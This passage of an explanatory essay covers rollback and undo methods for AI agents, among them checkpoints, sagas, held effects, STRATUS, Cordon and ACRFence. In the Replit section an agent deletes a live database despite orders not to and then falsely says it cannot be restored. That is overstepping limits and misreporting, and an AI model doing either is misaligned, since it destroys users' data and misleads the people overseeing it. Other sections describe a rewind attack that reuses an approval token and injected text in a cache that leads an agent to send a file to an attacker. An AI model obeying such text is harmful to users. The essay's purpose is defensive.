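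An action's class can also change over time. A flight booking that the company can cancel for a fee today may be non-refundable next week. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but not the disclosure of a password.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. It works like this:

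1. Before a risky piece of work, the harness saves the agent's context and the files it may change.
2. The agent does the work.
3. Software or a person checks the result.
4. If the result is bad, the harness restores the copy, and the agent tries again.

In the trip example, restoring the agent removes the wrong details from its context and deletes the itinerary. The airline and the hotel still have the bookings and keep the 700 dollars. The restored agent also has no record of the bookings, so it may book another trip for the right Sam while the company is still paying for the first one.

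Checkpoints work better when the agent is changing a system that keeps a record of its own settings. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents to repair faults in cloud services. Before each repair, it records the system's state and gives that state a severity score based on alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. A repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS records each change on a stack. If the score is higher at the end, an undo agent reverses the changes, newest first, and the repair agent tries another plan. Otherwise, the changes stay.

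STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

In a test of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it could not retry. The test was small and the model is old, but the gap between three and nine is large, and a believable explanation is that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix.

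STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems in a second test. That result is less impressive because a quirk of the test helped it in eight problems, where restarting the failing components removed the planted faults. A lasting fault, such as a wrong setting, would have come back.

The researchers prove that the severity score is never higher after an attempt than before it, provided that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They acknowledge that exact restoration is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for interactions with outside services. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30, and customers would have had worse service until the undo agent brought it back to 15.

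### Compensating actions in reverse order

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle long database jobs that can't be undone in one go. Applied to an agent, it has four steps:

1. Before the job starts, the developer pairs each action with another that offsets it, such as booking a hotel with cancelling it.
2. Each time an action succeeds, software records it along with whatever the cancellation will need, such as a booking number.
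3. If a later action fails, the software goes back through the record and runs the compensating actions, newest first.
4. If a compensating action fails too, the software tries again or calls a person.

The order of undoing actions matters because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If a hotel gave a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first could raise the hotel's price.

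When the confirmation email bounces, the software cancels the hotel for free and then the flight for a fee of, say, 60 dollars. The company gets back 640 of its 700 dollars. Nobody received the email, so it needs no correction. The saga doesn't change the agent's context, so the harness should also restore a checkpoint and add a note about what went wrong.

Some systems have a model write the compensating actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites SagaLLM, which writes them while planning the work. This saves developers work, but a model that booked the wrong trip could also write the wrong cancellation.

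An agent doesn't always have to undo everything. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and going back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. However, they designed the rule for users who change their minds, and it wouldn't be enough for Sam's trip. The earliest conflicting action there is booking the flight, and going back to just before it would leave the wrong Sam in the context, because the error came earlier, in the directory search.

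A saga also requires knowing which actions succeeded. If the hotel's reply gets lost, the software can't determine whether there is a booking to cancel. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs in which the confirmation arrived. They also succeeded in only 46.7% of those completed cases when the confirmation was lost.

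Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of runs. Attaching a unique key to each request lowered this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported such keys. Those three tasks had no duplicates. Keeping a private log of the agent's own requests hardly helped, with duplicates in 51.7% of runs, because the log couldn't show what the service had done. The travel software should therefore check with the hotel whether the booking exists before it cancels or repeats anything.

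### Holding effects until someone has checked them

The cheapest effect to undo is one that hasn't happened yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that treats a whole task as one transaction, which either takes effect or leaves no trace:

1. When the agent changes a file, Cordon changes a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does.
2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox and doesn't send it. It also records which earlier results the request was based on.
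3. At the end, Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting requests together.
4. If they pass, it applies the changes and sends the requests. If they fail, it throws both away.

Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the summary comes from a log containing a secret, so Cordon checks whether it may go to that channel.

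The designers tested Cordon on 45 tasks with a harmful effect built in. An ordinary agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Their imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The designers built the tasks around risks that appear only across several steps, which Cordon specifically checks for, so the perfect score does not show how well it would stop other kinds of harm. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

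The tests of local rollback are easier to interpret. The designers tested five failures three times each and compared Cordon with Git, the version-control program most developers would use to undo changes. Git's basic restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the work couldn't continue in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough Git reset worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed file permissions, which Git doesn't fully track. Cordon worked in all 15 and took about four milliseconds.

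Cordon can't recall a request it has sent or hold back actions that don't pass through it. While a booking waits in the outbox, the last seat on the flight may sell, and the agent can't put a booking number in the email because the airline hasn't issued one yet.

In Sam's case, the email would not bounce while it was in the outbox. The company would find the mistake in time only if the final check compared the traveller with the list of current staff. Otherwise the bookings would go out, the email would bounce, and the company would again have to cancel them.

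| Method | Flight | Hotel | Confirmation email | Itinerary file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | Company still pays 400 dollars | Company still pays 300 dollars | Bounced, but a delivered one would stay delivered | Gone |
| Run compensating actions | 340 dollars back | 300 dollars back | Bounced, but a correction could follow a delivered one | Gone, if deleting it is one of the actions |
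| Hold effects, and the check finds the mistake | Never bought | Never booked | Never sent | Never saved |
| Hold effects, and the check misses the mistake | Needs a cancellation | Needs a cancellation | Bounces after the bookings | Needs deleting |

### How a restored agent can pay twice

A rollback can also cause damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls, and a broken reply from the service crashes the agent. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

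An ordinary program that restarts can repeat a payment request with the same number, so the bank would recognise the repeat, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and may change it. In a simulation, an agent running Qwen3-32B paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice against a server that checked only whether the token was genuine, and it worked both times. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it refused every attempt. Restricting the token to Alice's data should also prevent the agent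 from using it to delete Bob's.

The server's list is the only remedy they tested. They also propose ACRFence, a program that would keep a record of irreversible actions where a restore can't change it. After a restore, a model would compare each new request with the record. If the agent asked for the same payment again, ACRFence would return the old result without paying. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone confirmed that the change was intentional. Nobody has built ACRFence yet, and the model could make mistakes when comparing requests. For payments, it is probably safer to have ordinary software create the reference number and keep it outside the state that the harness restores, much as CapLease does for ordinary retries.

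Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and tools and found reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

### Rejected text that stays in a cache

Even the agent's context can be hard to restore, because the model's server may keep using a cache that reflects text the harness has deleted, as in the kettle-recall example.

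Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with an agent that had to send a sensitive file to an approved finance desk. The agent read something that named an attacker's address as the recipient. The application rejected that part of the work and removed it from the conversation, but kept the cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent then sent the file to the attacker, even though the text it received for that step didn't contain the address. With a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation, the agent never sent the file to the attacker.

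The 63 cases combine seven openly available models, three places to put the address and three ways of wording it. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none, so a different choice of models would have given a very different total. The comparison between the old cache and the rebuilt one is much stronger evidence, because nothing else differed. A plain statement of the recipient, without an order, was enough to mislead the agent in seven of 21 cases.

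Using a framework's official rollback feature didn't help. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph's rollback feature, which correctly removed the text but was never advertised as affecting the cache. The agent still sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases.

Three remedies stopped every attack: rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the rejected work, and restoring a saved copy. The last two were tested only on the four models that had failed. Telling the model to distrust rejected content only reduced the failures from 25 of 45 to 14.

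Many large services don't have this problem. Caches like the one in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reuse earlier computation only for text in the current request. Zhang and Yang couldn't establish how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. A developer who runs a model and keeps its cache between turns should clear the rejected part after every rollback.

### The Replit deletion

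In July 2025, Replit's agent erased a database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for software founders, while SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by SFist (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit had deleted the entire database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

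According to SaaStr, the main cause was that the development and live versions shared a database. The team had assumed each version had its own, and the agent had direct access to the shared one. The agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty, although the team had repeatedly told it not to make changes, including eleven times in capital letters.

When asked about the deletion, the agent called it a catastrophic error and, according to TechTarget, falsely claimed that the database couldn't be rolled back. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first. But The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin tried it and got his data back, according to Vanlightly's essay on repairing damage done by AI.

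Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That may be why it gave the wrong answer, but an agent's answer isn't proof even when it has better documents. Someone who has lost data should look for the backups and try to restore them to a separate copy, whatever the agent reports.

Even a successful rollback can erase changes people wanted to keep. Replit's rollback removed everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. On a live system, it could also delete new customers' records.

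Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the separation was soon being tested and was due to reach all users within weeks, with no action needed from them. Replit was also working on staging environments. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes checkpoints that save the whole state of a project and better access to documentation for the agent.

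Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores every warning. It also means the live database needs its own backups. When there was only one database, rolling back the development version probably restored the live data too.

### Deciding more before the action runs

Lemkin was lucky that the deletion could be reversed. PocketOS's agent deleted the attached backups along with the data, so PocketOS had to wait for its hosting company to recover them.

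Zhai and colleagues write that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still can't unsend an email. If an agent takes an action that conflicts with what the user wants and can't be offset, no later plan can fully satisfy the user. The less a company can undo, the more it has to decide before the action runs, whether through a fixed limit, an approval or a check on the outbox.

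The company can also change the tools so that fewer actions are final. STRATUS does this when it moves a file to a backup volume. A travel company could ask its airline for fares it can hold for a day, and a shop could leave large refunds pending for an hour.

Refusing every action that can't be undone is a poor substitute for rollback. POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to reverse each action before it runs and blocks the action if it finds no good enough way. In simulated customer-service work, this raised average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the weaker models with airline bookings, but stronger models usually did worse. In the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so blocking may have been right in some cases. Still, a shop has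 to do some things that can't be undone, such as shipping orders and paying suppliers, and customers want some changes to be permanent.

One objection to promising undo is that it may make people careless. A clerk who believes she can reverse any booking has less reason to read it first. This is plausible, given how readily people approve an agent's requests even without such a promise. It is also partly sensible, because a clerk with limited attention should give less of it to moving a file than to paying a stranger.

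Relying on undo is risky because an action may turn out to be irreversible, or the time for undoing it may run out. Someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone, and a clerk who expects to fix things later may not look again until it is too late. An approval prompt could therefore show how much undoing the action would cost and how long it will remain possible. For Sam's flight, it might show that cancelling costs 60 dollars until Friday and the full 400 after that.
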